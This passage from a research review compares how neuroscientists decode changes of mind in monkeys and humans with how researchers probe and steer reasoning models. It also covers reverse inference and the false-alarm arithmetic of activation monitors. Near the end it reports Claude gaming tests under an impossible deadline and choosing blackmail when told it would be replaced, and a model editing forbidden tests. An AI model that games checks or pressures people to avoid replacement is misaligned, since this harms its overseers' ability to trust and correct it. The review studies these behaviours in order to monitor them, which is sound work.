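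The direction worked about as well when Ward and colleagues calculated it from the base model's activations on the same text. But steering the base model with it produced no backtracking. They conclude that training taught the reasoning model to use a representation that the base model already had. The direction does not itself raise the score of "wait", so the representation appears to do more than promote that one word.

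The direction would be a poor warning signal for backtracking because it is active throughout much of the text, often with no backtracking nearby, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is absent. A direction can evidently influence an event without predicting it. Random noise also made "wait" more common, so disruption may explain part of the steering effect.

### A word as the marker of an event

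The word "wait" is an unreliable sign that a model is changing course. In a comparison by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4o labeled only 63 percent of sentences containing the word as backtracking, and 35 percent of the sentences it labeled as backtracking didn't contain the word. When the researchers judged the "wait" sentences themselves, they counted about 83 percent as backtracking, so some of the disagreement came from GPT-4o's labeling errors. Under strong steering, agreement with GPT-4o fell to 48 percent. This casts some doubt on the steering result, because the researchers measured success by counting words.

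Even a correctly identified "wait" can serve different functions. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, stopped models at many points in their reasoning, made them answer and recorded the probability of the correct answer. It tended to rise in a sudden jump. A "wait" before the largest jump typically reconsidered the reasoning so far, while a "wait" after it typically double-checked an answer the model had already reached. They sorted the "wait"s by position and not by what the sentences did, so each group probably contains some of the other kind. (Every run also has a largest jump, even if it is small.)

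What "wait" does also depends on the model. Hwang and colleagues compared two reasoning models built on the same base, one trained on about 800,000 examples and the other on about 1,000. In the first, a "wait" written before the jump in the probability of the right answer was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points. The second model wrote about one and a half times as many "wait"s before the jump, but most were followed by little change. An average aligned on every "wait" would therefore mix changes of direction with routine checks and habitual uses of the word.

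Grading each step for backtracking avoids relying on one word, but requires choosing a threshold. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) had Qwen3-8B score every line of 6,000 of its own solutions to competition mathematics problems. With a threshold between 20 and 40 out of 100, 93 to 96 percent of correct solutions to the 2024 problems contained at least one backtrack, and the first typically came after about 2,000 words. With a threshold of 50 or 60, 77 to 80 percent contained one, and the first typically came after about 2,500 words. Any lead time measured from these backtracks would shift with the threshold.

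The backtracks also came in clusters. In wrong solutions at the lower thresholds, more than 90 percent of backtracks belonged to a group whose members were no more than 500 words apart. The text before one backtrack therefore often contains another, which makes that text a bad baseline.

### Rerunning a model from the same point

Researchers can estimate how predictable a switch is by rerunning a model from the same point, which they can't do with a person. They keep the text up to some token and let the model continue from it many times with different random draws. Suppose a list of animals has reached a comma, and 30 of 100 continuations name an animal from a new category next. The chance of a switch at that comma is then about 0.3, give or take 0.09. The activations at the comma are identical in all 100 continuations, so they can't be used to predict which 30 will switch, which depends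 only on the random draws. In a person, unexplained variation might also be random, or it might come from brain activity that nobody measured.

This limits how well any signal can forecast a switch, and the limit depends on how much the chance of a switch varies between prefixes. If the chance were 0.3 at every comma, even a perfect signal would have an AUROC of 0.5. If it were 0.1 at half of the commas and 0.5 at the other half, then out of 1,000 commas, the first half would produce 50 switches and 450 non-switches, and the second half 250 of each. A signal that gave the exact chance at every comma would then have an AUROC of 0.74. With chances of 0 and 0.6, the AUROC would be 0.86.

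Gemma-2-9B switched at 29 percent of animals, close to the rate in these examples. We therefore can't tell from the score of 0.72 alone whether its classifier is nearly perfect or fairly mediocre.

Predicting whether the next animal will come from a new category doesn't require reruns. The model's output assigns a probability to every possible next token, and adding up the probabilities of those that begin an animal from a new category gives the chance of a switch. (Names that share a first token need another step.) The preceding text determines both the activations and these probabilities, so a probe at the comma can't do better than the full sum. Leckie and colleagues found that animals that began a new category had lower output probabilities than other animals, but they did not compare their classifier with a forecast based on the output. A probe is worth having if it gives an earlier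 warning or beats the estimate an operator can get from the output. That estimate may be crude when an event takes many tokens.

Reruns can also define what counts as a change of course. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), by Eric Bigelow and colleagues, resamples a response from each of its tokens to find forking tokens, where a different choice leads to a very different outcome. Resampling just before and just after a "wait" would show whether the word changed where the reasoning was going. A simpler method is to find tokens where the model is uncertain what to write next, but *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that this also picks out trivial choices, such as between "company" and "company's". Continuing the text from each alternative shows whether the choice affects the outcome.

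However, analysing a single response this way can take millions of tokens. *Forking Fast* (2026) reduces this number by pooling results from neighbouring tokens in the stretches between forks, where the chances change little. Estimates within those stretches then take about a fifteenth as many tokens, and finding the forks takes about a quarter as many.

Estimates based on few continuations can mislead. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) ran ten continuations after every sentence to estimate how likely a model was to behave in a certain way, such as complying with a request. In one case the estimate was 70 percent when the opening began with "Okay" and 40 percent when it began with "Alright". They present this as a large effect of a minor difference in wording, but chance could easily produce a difference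 of seven continuations against four.

A probe that estimates the result of these reruns would take much less compute during a run. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, trained such probes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as it worked through ten multiple-choice mathematics problems. They also trained probes on a Gemma model that read the same text, to test whether Llama's activations held information that the text did not. On a measure of error where 0 is perfect, the Llama probe scored 0.11 and the Gemma probe 0.19, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. This suggests that some of the information is specific to the model writing the text, although the Gemma model was also smaller and may have processed the text less well. Both probes were tested on tokens from the problems they were trained on, where neighbouring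 tokens have similar rerun results, so both scores probably understate the error on new problems.

On new prompts across four models and six kinds of behaviour, Kortukov and colleagues' probes identified the more likely outcome 64 to 91 percent of the time. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour was already visible in the text, did much worse early in the reasoning. So a detector that works well when an event occurs may be poor at predicting it. But the study compared its probes with random guessing and the average for each set of prompts, so they could have done well partly by recognising requests that the model usually refuses, much as failure probes can recognise hard tasks.

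## Tracking a change of mind live in monkeys and in reasoning models

Neuroscientists have come closest to tracking a change of mind in real time in experiments where monkeys choose between two options. Their decoders estimate, many times a second, which option the animal favours. The decoders can detect a change of mind before the animal moves, though they don't forecast one. Researchers can check an estimate by making the animal choose at that moment.

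### Decisions decoded on single trials

In *Dynamics of Neural Population Responses in Prefrontal Cortex Indicate Changes of Mind* (2014), Kiani, Cueva and colleagues recorded from two macaques doing the same moving-dots task that features in the dispute over stepping and ramping. The dots moved for 800 milliseconds, and after a further delay a cue signaled the monkey to look at its chosen target. A grid of 96 electrodes in the prearcuate gyrus, part of the frontal cortex, recorded 100 to 250 neurons or small groups of neurons at once.

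A linear classifier combined their firing rates in each 100-millisecond window into a single number $d$, called the decision variable. Its sign gives the predicted choice, and its size gives the probability of that choice:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|d|}}.$$

A value of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73 percent, and a value of 3 to 95 percent. On trials not used for training, the classifier predicted the choice correctly 86 percent of the time just before the cue. Predictions from single units were correct 56 percent of the time on average.

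On a minority of trials, the decision variable crossed zero during the trial, as though the monkey had changed its mind. Kiani and colleagues tested this interpretation using the delay, which varied randomly (from 323 to 1,073 milliseconds in some sessions). Short and long trials are identical until the shortest delay has passed, so the short trials show what the monkey would have chosen if the long ones had ended early. The classifier was right on 76 percent of trials with the shortest delays and 87 percent of those with the longest.

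The decoder works on average at each moment, but a particular zero crossing may still be an error. If the monkey's decision never changed and the decoder's errors at two moments were independent, a decoder with 76 percent accuracy would give opposite signs at those moments on 36 percent of trials (2 × 0.76 × 0.24). Kiani and colleagues acknowledge that counting every sign change can include noise, and they checked whether the crossings behaved like changes of mind in earlier behavioural studies. The crossings were more common when the motion was weak, became rarer as the delay went on, and went from the wrong target to the correct one more often than the reverse. Noise could explain the first two findings, because the decision variable is closer to zero with weak motion and early in the delay. It is less likely to explain the third, since steady noise should produce about as many crossings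 in each direction.

The number of crossings also depends on where the electrodes are. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* reports that apparent changes of mind were common in the rats' anterior dorsal striatum and rare in their frontal orienting fields.

### Stopping the trial at a chosen value

*Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time* (Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues, 2021) removed much of this doubt by running the decoder during the trial and letting it control the display. Two monkeys judged moving dots and reached for a target, while 192 electrodes recorded from the parts of the cortex that plan and produce arm movements. The researchers had trained the decoder on earlier recordings, so every trial was new to it. Every 10 milliseconds, it updated the decision variable using the preceding 50 to 100 milliseconds of activity.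 For the longest displays, it correctly predicted the choice 99 percent of the time in one monkey and 98 percent in the other.

In the first experiment, the researchers set a boundary for the decision variable between 0.5 and 5 units. When the variable reached it, the dots disappeared within 34 milliseconds and the monkey had to choose. If the decoder was accurate, the monkey should choose the predicted target 73 percent of the time at a boundary of 1. Over 5,876 trials, the observed frequencies differed from the predicted ones by an average of 1.7 percentage points in one monkey and 1.9 in the other. This is a much stricter test than overall accuracy, because the decoder has to be right about how uncertain the monkey is.

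A decoder could do fairly well just by tracking the dots, so Peixoto and colleagues compared several predictors. The motion on the screen predicted 74.5 percent of one monkey's choices and 71.5 percent of the other's. Adding the average decision variable for that strength of motion and that moment in the trial raised this by 2 to 3 points, while adding the trial's own decision variable raised it by more than 10. The decoder predicted choices less well from activity more than 100 milliseconds before the dots stopped, whereas a signal that only marked a lasting state would not have become outdated so quickly.

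In the second experiment, the dots stopped when the decoder detected a change of mind. A change counted only if the decision variable moved far enough from zero on both sides of the crossing and kept each sign for long enough. The researchers detected 2,712 changes this way, and they had the same three properties that Kiani and colleagues had found. Choices after a change differed from the decoder's predictions by an average of 3.8 points in one monkey and 9.3 points in the other, for which the decoder was overconfident. The monkey's answer confirms only the preference after the crossing. Evidence for the earlier preference comes indirectly from the first experiment, which showed what a given value of the decision variable usually meant.

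In the third experiment, the researchers changed the evidence when the decision variable reached a chosen boundary between 1 and 4. They added a faint 200-millisecond pulse of leftward or rightward motion, then stopped the dots. The pulses were so weak that measuring their effect took more than 39,000 trials. The pulses swayed the monkeys less when the decision variable was already high. High values tend to occur late in a trial, so the researchers also compared trials of similar length, and the difference remained. This suggests that a high value reflects some commitment to the choice, which accuracy alone could not have shown. The researchers regard the decision variable as a proxy, since it uses a small sample of neurons and assumes a linear relationship. They also manipulated the dots, not the neurons, so the experiment doesn't establish that these neurons cause the choice.

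### Stop signals before a movement

In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a live decoder to test whether people can cancel a movement after the readiness potential has begun. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, an overview from the same research group, describes the experiment. Ten people played against a computer, pressing a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They won a point if they pressed while the light on the screen was green and lost one if they pressed after it turned red.

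In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. In the next two stages, a classifier trained on EEG from the first stage turned the light red whenever it predicted a movement. The share of trials in which people pressed the button before the light changed fell from about two thirds to one third. In another 20 percent of trials they pressed too late, and in 15 percent they started to move but stopped before pressing.

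Electrodes on the calf recorded when each movement began. People hardly ever moved if the light had turned red more than 200 milliseconds before the muscle would have become active. If it turned red later than that, they could not avoid starting the movement, although they could sometimes stop it partway through. The readiness potential begins much earlier, so people can still change their minds during most of it.

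The evidence for early cancellations is less direct, because a person who cancels before moving looks the same as one who never intended to move. To separate the two, the researchers made 40 percent of trials in the later stages silent: the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green. Many silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement, whereas people almost never moved after such early predictions when the light turned red. But a silent trial continued until the person pressed the button, so a movement eventually followed every false alarm too. Better evidence comes from brain rhythms that weaken before a movement and have a different source from the readiness potential. These rhythms had weakened in later-stage trials that ended without a movement, but not when the light had turned red at random, so at least some of those later-stage trials were probably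 real cancellations.

The 200 milliseconds is an average, and the overview warns that it may be impossible to tell on a single trial whether the point of no return has passed. It therefore advises against using such predictions to trigger critical actions. The deadline matters less for an AI agent, because software can hold back an action until a check has finished.

### Decoding a reasoning model's final answer early

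Reasoning models write at length before they answer, which leaves time to decode the answer in advance. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, using four-option multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

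The researchers compared three ways to predict the final answer from unfinished reasoning. The first used a probe to read the model's activations. The second, a forced answer, cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option immediately. The third used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor, which read the reasoning so far and named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or none if the text gave no clear sign.

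An ordinary linear probe that read one token at a time almost completely failed on DeepSeek-R1. It was right 31.9 percent of the time on MMLU, where chance is about 28 percent. A probe that pooled over all the tokens so far was right 88.0 percent of the time. In its basic form, such a probe computes

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\, V h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{q\cdot h_u}},$$

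where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $V$ turns it into a score for each option, and $q$ determines how much weight the token gets. The probe learns $V$ and $q$ in training. A token in the middle of a calculation may carry no information about the answer, even if a token fifty words earlier did. The pooling probe can give the earlier token most of the weight, while the single-token probe has to work with whichever token comes last.

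A flexible probe might also compute answers itself instead of reading them from the model. Boppana and colleagues trained the same probe on random labels as a control, and it scored 28.2 percent. This control is weaker than it looks, because even a flexible probe can't learn anything from random labels that would help on new questions. The probe's transfer from MMLU to GPQA-Diamond is more convincing. Without further training, it reached an accuracy of 67.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7 percent for GPT-OSS.

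On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved gradually. The researchers summarised this by measuring how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning and averaging the difference from the monitor's rate. A value near zero means the method and the monitor improved at about the same rate.

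| Difference from the text monitor | Probe | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing as if undecided after its answer has become predictable. In one example, the probe assigned more than 90 percent confidence to one meaning of "New World Order" before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

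The contrast between easy and hard questions is clear for DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose values on GPQA-Diamond were still more than half those on MMLU. The instruction to give no answer when in doubt also accounts for some of the gap, since a monitor that guessed more readily would probably have caught up sooner.

The probe's confidence was well calibrated for DeepSeek-R1 on both MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. The researchers calculated that stopping the model once the probe reached 95 percent confidence on MMLU would keep 97 percent of the model's accuracy and save 68 percent of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80 percent confidence would keep the same share of accuracy and save half the tokens. For GPT-OSS, the probe was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

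### Backtracking and shifts in the probe

If the probe tracks the model's current answer, the probe's output should shift when the model's text changes course. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark "inflections", the steps where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They counted a response as high-confidence if the probe stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. Of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses on MMLU, 215 met this standard.

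DeepSeek-R1 had 0.020 inflections per step in its high-confidence responses and 0.045 in the others. For backtracking alone, the rates were 0.001 and 0.003. GPT-OSS had 0.053 inflections per step in its high-confidence responses and 0.096 in the rest. According to the abstract, inflections occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts, but they were only about twice as common outside the high-confidence group. Those other responses aren't limited to large shifts either, because they include any response in which the probe was ever below 90 percent.

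The difficulty of the question could also explain this difference, because a hard question makes the probe less confident and gives the model more to reconsider. As with failed agent runs, comparing repeated attempts at the same question would test this.

A direct link in time between shifts in the model's answer and inflections in its reasoning would be better evidence, but the results are inconsistent. The researchers defined a shift as a change of 20 percent in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next, and looked for inflections in the following ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as likely after a shift as in stretches without one on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. Inflections did little to predict later shifts on either set. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, a reconsideration followed 59 percent of shifts and 35 percent of stretches without a shift, but inflections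 also seemed to precede shifts. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS had fewer inflections after shifts than elsewhere. Different thresholds and window lengths changed the pattern substantially, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable local relationship.

Even the doubling on MMLU partly reflects which responses the windows came from. A high-confidence response can't contain a 20-point shift, because its probability stays between 90 and 100 percent. All the windows after shifts came from less confident responses, which have more reconsiderations anyway. At the reported rates, if steps are independent, a ten-step window would contain a reconsideration about 29 percent of the time in a less confident response and 14 percent of the time in a confident one. If 40 percent of the comparison windows came from confident responses, this difference alone would make reconsiderations about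 1.25 times as likely after a shift. Comparing windows from the same response would be fairer.

Pooling may also blur the timing. A heavily weighted token from early in the reasoning continues to influence the probe at later steps, whereas the decoder in the monkey experiments used no more than the last 100 milliseconds. Individual cases can still look convincing. On a question about Python 3, the probe assigned 90 percent confidence to an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model's reasoning mentioned the difference between the versions, and the probe switched to the correct option at about the same time.

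### Answers that reverse without any text

In a latent reasoning model, the extra computation happens before the model writes anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeatedly passes its activations through the same four layers. The number of passes varied at random during training, so the output layers can turn the activations after any pass into an answer, and researchers can read Huginn's current answer without a probe.

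Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions, each with its options in 25 different orders, and recorded the leading option after each of 30 passes. They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row, then a different option did the same and was the final answer. This happened in 32 percent of cases. For example, when told that starfish aren't fish and asked what they are, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

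In 72 percent of reversals, the model abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25 percent, but their figures for the three wrong options add up to 100 percent, so a third would be a fairer comparison. The new answer was right in 52 percent of reversals. The model was also 34 percent more accurate in cases with a reversal than in the rest, but the two groups included partly different questions, so this doesn't show that reversing made it more accurate.

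A reversal could simply be the difference between an unfinished computation and a finished one, since an option has to lead for only three of 30 passes to count as a preference. But Huginn wrote nothing between its first preference and its second, so it can't have been reacting to its own text, which is the explanation that best fits Llama-3.3-70B's restarts. Cui and Ye tested only one small model, so it is unclear whether larger ones behave the same way.

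### The current answer and the final answer

The monkey experiments decoded what the animal would choose if it had to choose now. The probe in *Reasoning Theater* learned to predict the answer the model would eventually give, which can be different. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show why this matters for detecting a change of course. If $\Phi_t$ is the exact probability, given everything written up to step $t$, that the final answer will be correct, then

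$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi_{t+1} \mid \text{text up to } t] = \Phi_t.$$

On average, the next value of a perfect forecast equals its current value. If the forecast probability that a model will end on a particular option is 80 percent, and the text implies that it will fall to 60, it should already be 60. Such a forecast therefore can't give advance warning of its own reversal. It may also stay still during a reconsideration that was predictable from the earlier text, which could be one reason for the mixed timing results. The answer the model would give now, by contrast, can drift in a predictable direction.

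Zhou and colleagues separated the current answer from the final answer in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. At 90 points where the model's current answer was right, they inserted a sentence that claimed a mistake and gave a wrong answer. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32.2 percent of the time. When they let the model continue, its final answer was right 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.4 percent without the insertion. A monitor of the current answer would have reported a change of mind in most cases, while one that forecast the final answer would have shown almost no change. Which monitor is more useful depends on whether the operator can act before the model recovers.

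Runs rarely lost a right answer for good. The researchers chose 379 points at which the current answer was right, without regard to how the run ended, and sampled four continuations from each. In 348 cases, all four kept the answer. Average accuracy can still fall for other reasons. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, it fell by 8.3 points among the runs still in progress, although the answers in those runs improved by 8.5 points. It fell because runs on easier questions finished and dropped out of the average.

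Text that looks like a change of mind often leaves the answer unchanged. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* that three models with 32 billion parameters proposed an answer about eight times per run on average, but in about 87 percent of runs it was the same answer every time. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) tried to identify runs where the prompt had given the answer away. Reversals in the forced answers had an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The time a model took to settle on its final answer was more informative.

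Cheng and colleagues also intervened at the moments when a model could either stop or reconsider. They asked the models to rate their confidence after each proposed answer and found the direction in the activations that separated high ratings from low ones. In Qwen 3 32B, subtracting this direction at the end of a proposal raised the probability of a word such as "wait" by 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered the probability by 22 points. General disruption is an unlikely explanation because subtracting and adding the direction had opposite effects. But the confidence ratings were only weakly related to whether the model stopped, with a rank correlation of 0.22 within runs. Like the direction that Ward and colleagues found for "wait", this one is much better for influencing backtracking than the ratings used to find it are for predicting it.

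The early-exit calculation in *Reasoning Theater* resembles the boundaries that Peixoto and colleagues set, but it uses recorded responses instead of intervening when the model reaches a boundary. A closer equivalent would pause a model on new questions whenever the probe's confidence reached 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent, force an answer, and compare it with a set of continuations from the same point. Adding a weak hint towards another option at each level would test whether the model, like the monkeys, becomes harder to sway as the probe's confidence rises.

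## Inferring a mental process from an active brain region or model feature

The anterior cingulate cortex is a likely source of the ERN, and neuroscientists have credited it with detecting errors, monitoring conflict and learning from outcomes. Brain scans also show activity there during studies of pain, emotion, attention, memory and reward, so activity in the region is not by itself a good sign that a person has just made a mistake or is torn between two responses. Inferring from this activity that one of these processes is under way is called reverse inference. Researchers make a similar inference about a language model when they see an active latent labeled with a concept and conclude that the model is using that concept.

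### Bayes' rule and Broca's area

Most brain imaging experiments show that a certain mental process activates a certain region. Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) describes an "epidemic" of reasoning in the other direction, from an active region to a mental process. In one study, the striatum, which responds to reward, was more active in rats when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding. That conclusion would follow only if nothing but reward activated the striatum.

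The strength of such an inference depends on how much more often the region is active when the process is under way than when it isn't. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and Bayes' rule says that

$$\frac{P(\text{process}\mid\text{active})}{P(\text{no process}\mid\text{active})} = \frac{P(\text{active}\mid\text{process})}{P(\text{active}\mid\text{no process})} \times \frac{P(\text{process})}{P(\text{no process})}.$$

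The last fraction is the prior odds, which express how likely the process was before anyone looked at the scan.

Poldrack applied the rule to Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe known for its role in language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19.1 percent) and 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8.5 percent). This gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3, which is weak evidence by the usual convention. If the prior probability that language is involved is 50 percent, activity in the area raises it to 69 percent. If the prior is instead 27 percent, the share of comparisons in the database that involved language, activity raises it to 45 percent.

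The Bayes factor also depends on the size of the region. It was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide at the same location and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Broca's area, as researchers usually define it, has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so many inferences from its activity are probably weak.

### The dispute over pain

In 2011, Tal Yarkoni, Poldrack and others introduced Neurosynth, which automated this kind of analysis. It collects brain coordinates and frequent words from thousands of published studies. For any location and any word, such as "pain", it estimates how much more often studies that use the word report activity there than studies that don't. The words are proxies for mental processes, which nobody has measured directly.

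Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used Neurosynth to examine the upper part of the anterior cingulate. For each of 21 words, including "pain", "conflict" and "error", studies using the word reported some activity in the region. But when they tested how well activity there predicted each word, only the pain words had strong support across most of the region. Of eight points along it, the evidence for "pain" passed their statistical threshold at seven, "conflict" at one, and "executive" and "salience" at none. They also argued that many studies mislabel activity in the supplementary motor areas, just above, as cingulate activity. Some of the evidence for conflict monitoring in the cingulate might therefore come from these neighbouring areas, where electrodes inside the brain have also recorded part of the ERN.

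Yarkoni objected in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* and again, after a reply, in *Still not selective*. Lieberman and Eisenberger had compared words by their z-scores, which measure how confidently one can rule out no association. A very high z-score is compatible with either a 25 percent or a 95 percent chance that a study is about pain.

Neurosynth also gives every word a prior of 50 percent by default, although "pain" appears in only about 3.5 percent of its studies. If the estimate for pain at some location is 75 percent with the default prior, the Bayes factor is 3, and a prior of 3.5 percent lowers the estimate to 10 percent. When Yarkoni used the real frequencies, the estimate for pain was 10 percent or less in most of the region. "Motor", which appears in about 18 percent of studies, was a better guess throughout the region, even though its z-scores were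 mostly lower.

Lieberman and Eisenberger had warned that an estimate of 0.82 did not mean an 82 percent chance. In their reply to Yarkoni, they said they meant only that pain activates the region more reliably than the other processes they compared. This claim is much more modest than the title suggests, and it doesn't justify inferring pain from a new scan.

In *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity near one of the eight points, to see what each study was about. The group included Yarkoni, Poldrack and Matthew Botvinick, who helped develop the conflict theory of the ERN. Twelve percent of the studies were about pain, and half were about cognition. According to a later review, *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, attention alone accounted for 19 percent.

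Lieberman, Eisenberger and two colleagues responded in *Reply to Wager et al.* (Torre, Lieberman and colleagues, 2016), whose title calls for "posterior probabilities with fair priors". They have a point about the priors, because the 3.5 percent measures how often neuroscientists write about pain, not how often people feel it. Yarkoni agrees that neither 3.5 nor 50 percent is realistic. The right prior depends on the experiment. If volunteers only look at pictures, the prior for pain might be 1 percent, and a Bayes factor of 3 raises it to 3 percent. If pain is already 90 percent likely, the same evidence raises it to 96 percent. In both cases, the conclusion depends mostly on what the experimenter knew before looking at the cingulate.

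### Reverse inference as graded evidence

Poldrack calls reverse inference an imperfect tool, but he doesn't want neuroscientists to give it up. Adding evidence from behaviour can improve it. In a study of moral dilemmas, activity in several brain regions suggested that some dilemmas engaged emotion more than others. The volunteers also took longer to approve of actions such as pushing someone off a bridge to save several others, which independently suggested an emotional conflict.

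*Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, by Calzavarini and Cevolani, defends a weak form of reverse inference, which is used to find hypotheses worth testing. In the strong form, a researcher accepts the best available explanation as true. Calzavarini and Cevolani give Lieberman and Eisenberger's paper as an example of the strong form. The best explanation on a short list may still be a bad one, and Yarkoni complained that the paper's main comparison was between pain and only three other groups of words. The weak form avoids this problem because a hypothesis with a 10 percent chance of being right can be worth an experiment.

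An experiment can sometimes avoid reverse inference. *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006) recommends choosing two conditions that differ in some mental process according to one theory but not according to its rival. If the two conditions produce different patterns of activity, this favours the first theory, even if the active regions have many other functions. In Henson's example, one region was more active when people remembered seeing a word, and another when the word only felt familiar, which seemed to favour the theory that memory involves two processes. A follow-up experiment suggested that the second region was responding to low confidence instead, so the conclusion still depended on which theories the researchers had thought of.

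### The same arithmetic for an AI alarm

An alarm on a language model can have a much higher Bayes factor than activity in Broca's area and still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose a probe raises an alarm before 90 percent of the turns in which a model changes course and before 10 percent of all other turns, which gives it a Bayes factor of 9. If the model changes course once in 1,000 turns, an alarm is right only about 0.9 percent of the time. The same probe's alarms are right much more often where course changes are common.

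| How often the model changes course | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 turns | 50% |
| 1 in 100 turns | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 turns | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 turns | 0.09% |

Waiting for repeated alarms can help. If several readings concern the same possible shift and their errors are independent, each alarm multiplies the odds of a shift by 9. At one shift per 1,000 turns, two alarms in a row are right 7.5 percent of the time, three 42 percent and four 87 percent. But only 66 percent of shifts will set off all four.

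The errors are unlikely to be independent, because whatever caused the first false alarm, such as a hard task, is often still there at the next reading. If half of all false alarms repeat, a second alarm multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a pair of alarms is correct 1.6 percent of the time. Reducing false alarms is more dependable, but the rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 0.09 percent for half of single alarms to be correct.

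### Latents and their labels

Labeling a latent makes it easy to overlook a reverse inference. McKenzie and colleagues originally called the 26 latents in their study of Llama-3.3-70B's restarts "off-topic detectors". The search that found these latents shows how they respond to off-topic text, but the name suggests that their activity means the text is off topic.

After comments from reviewers, McKenzie and colleagues changed the name to "self-correction-associated latents" because automatic labels are unreliable for many latents and roughly half of the 26 were more active on text that was on topic. Some of the labels also had more to do with how a text is organised, or with repairing a misunderstanding, than with its topic. Their figures and code still use the old abbreviation, with a warning not to read it as a claim about function.

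The new name is better because it fits the ablation result, although it is still unknown whether the latents can forecast a correction.

### A desperation vector in Claude

Researchers can also start from a concept and look for a matching direction in the model's activations. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the full paper of the same name, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report that Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, about characters who felt that emotion. They averaged the residual stream over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. Because unrelated properties of the text could still affect the resulting vectors, they also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral text varied most.

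In one programming task, Claude had to add up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and spiked when Claude considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without working in general. It subsided once the tests passed. Across a set of similar tasks, steering with this vector increased such cheating, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it. Anthropic suggests that developers could monitor the vectors for early warning of misbehaviour.

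A monitor would need to know whose desperation it had found. In another test, Claude played an email assistant at a company that planned to replace it, and it had the chance to blackmail an executive over an affair. The vector was active when Claude read the executive's own desperate emails, and again when Claude reasoned about its situation and chose blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that these vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, and don't keep track of one character's emotions over time. An alarm on the vector alone would probably go off when a user wrote about being evicted. (Nor do the researchers take it as evidence that Claude feels anything.)

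### A "going badly" state before cheating

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in model activations that represents a task going badly. They had three open models write short passages about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering a corrupted backup, in which the work was going either well or badly. They told the models not to use emotional language or state how the task was going. None of the passages involved cheating. The researchers subtracted the average activations for tasks going well from those for tasks going badly, and called the result "task badness".

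They then tested whether this state comes before reward hacking, or getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. In the main experiment, Qwen3.6-27B had to fix a program whose tests contradicted each other, so no honest solution could pass. A run counted as cheating if the model edited the tests, which the instructions forbade.

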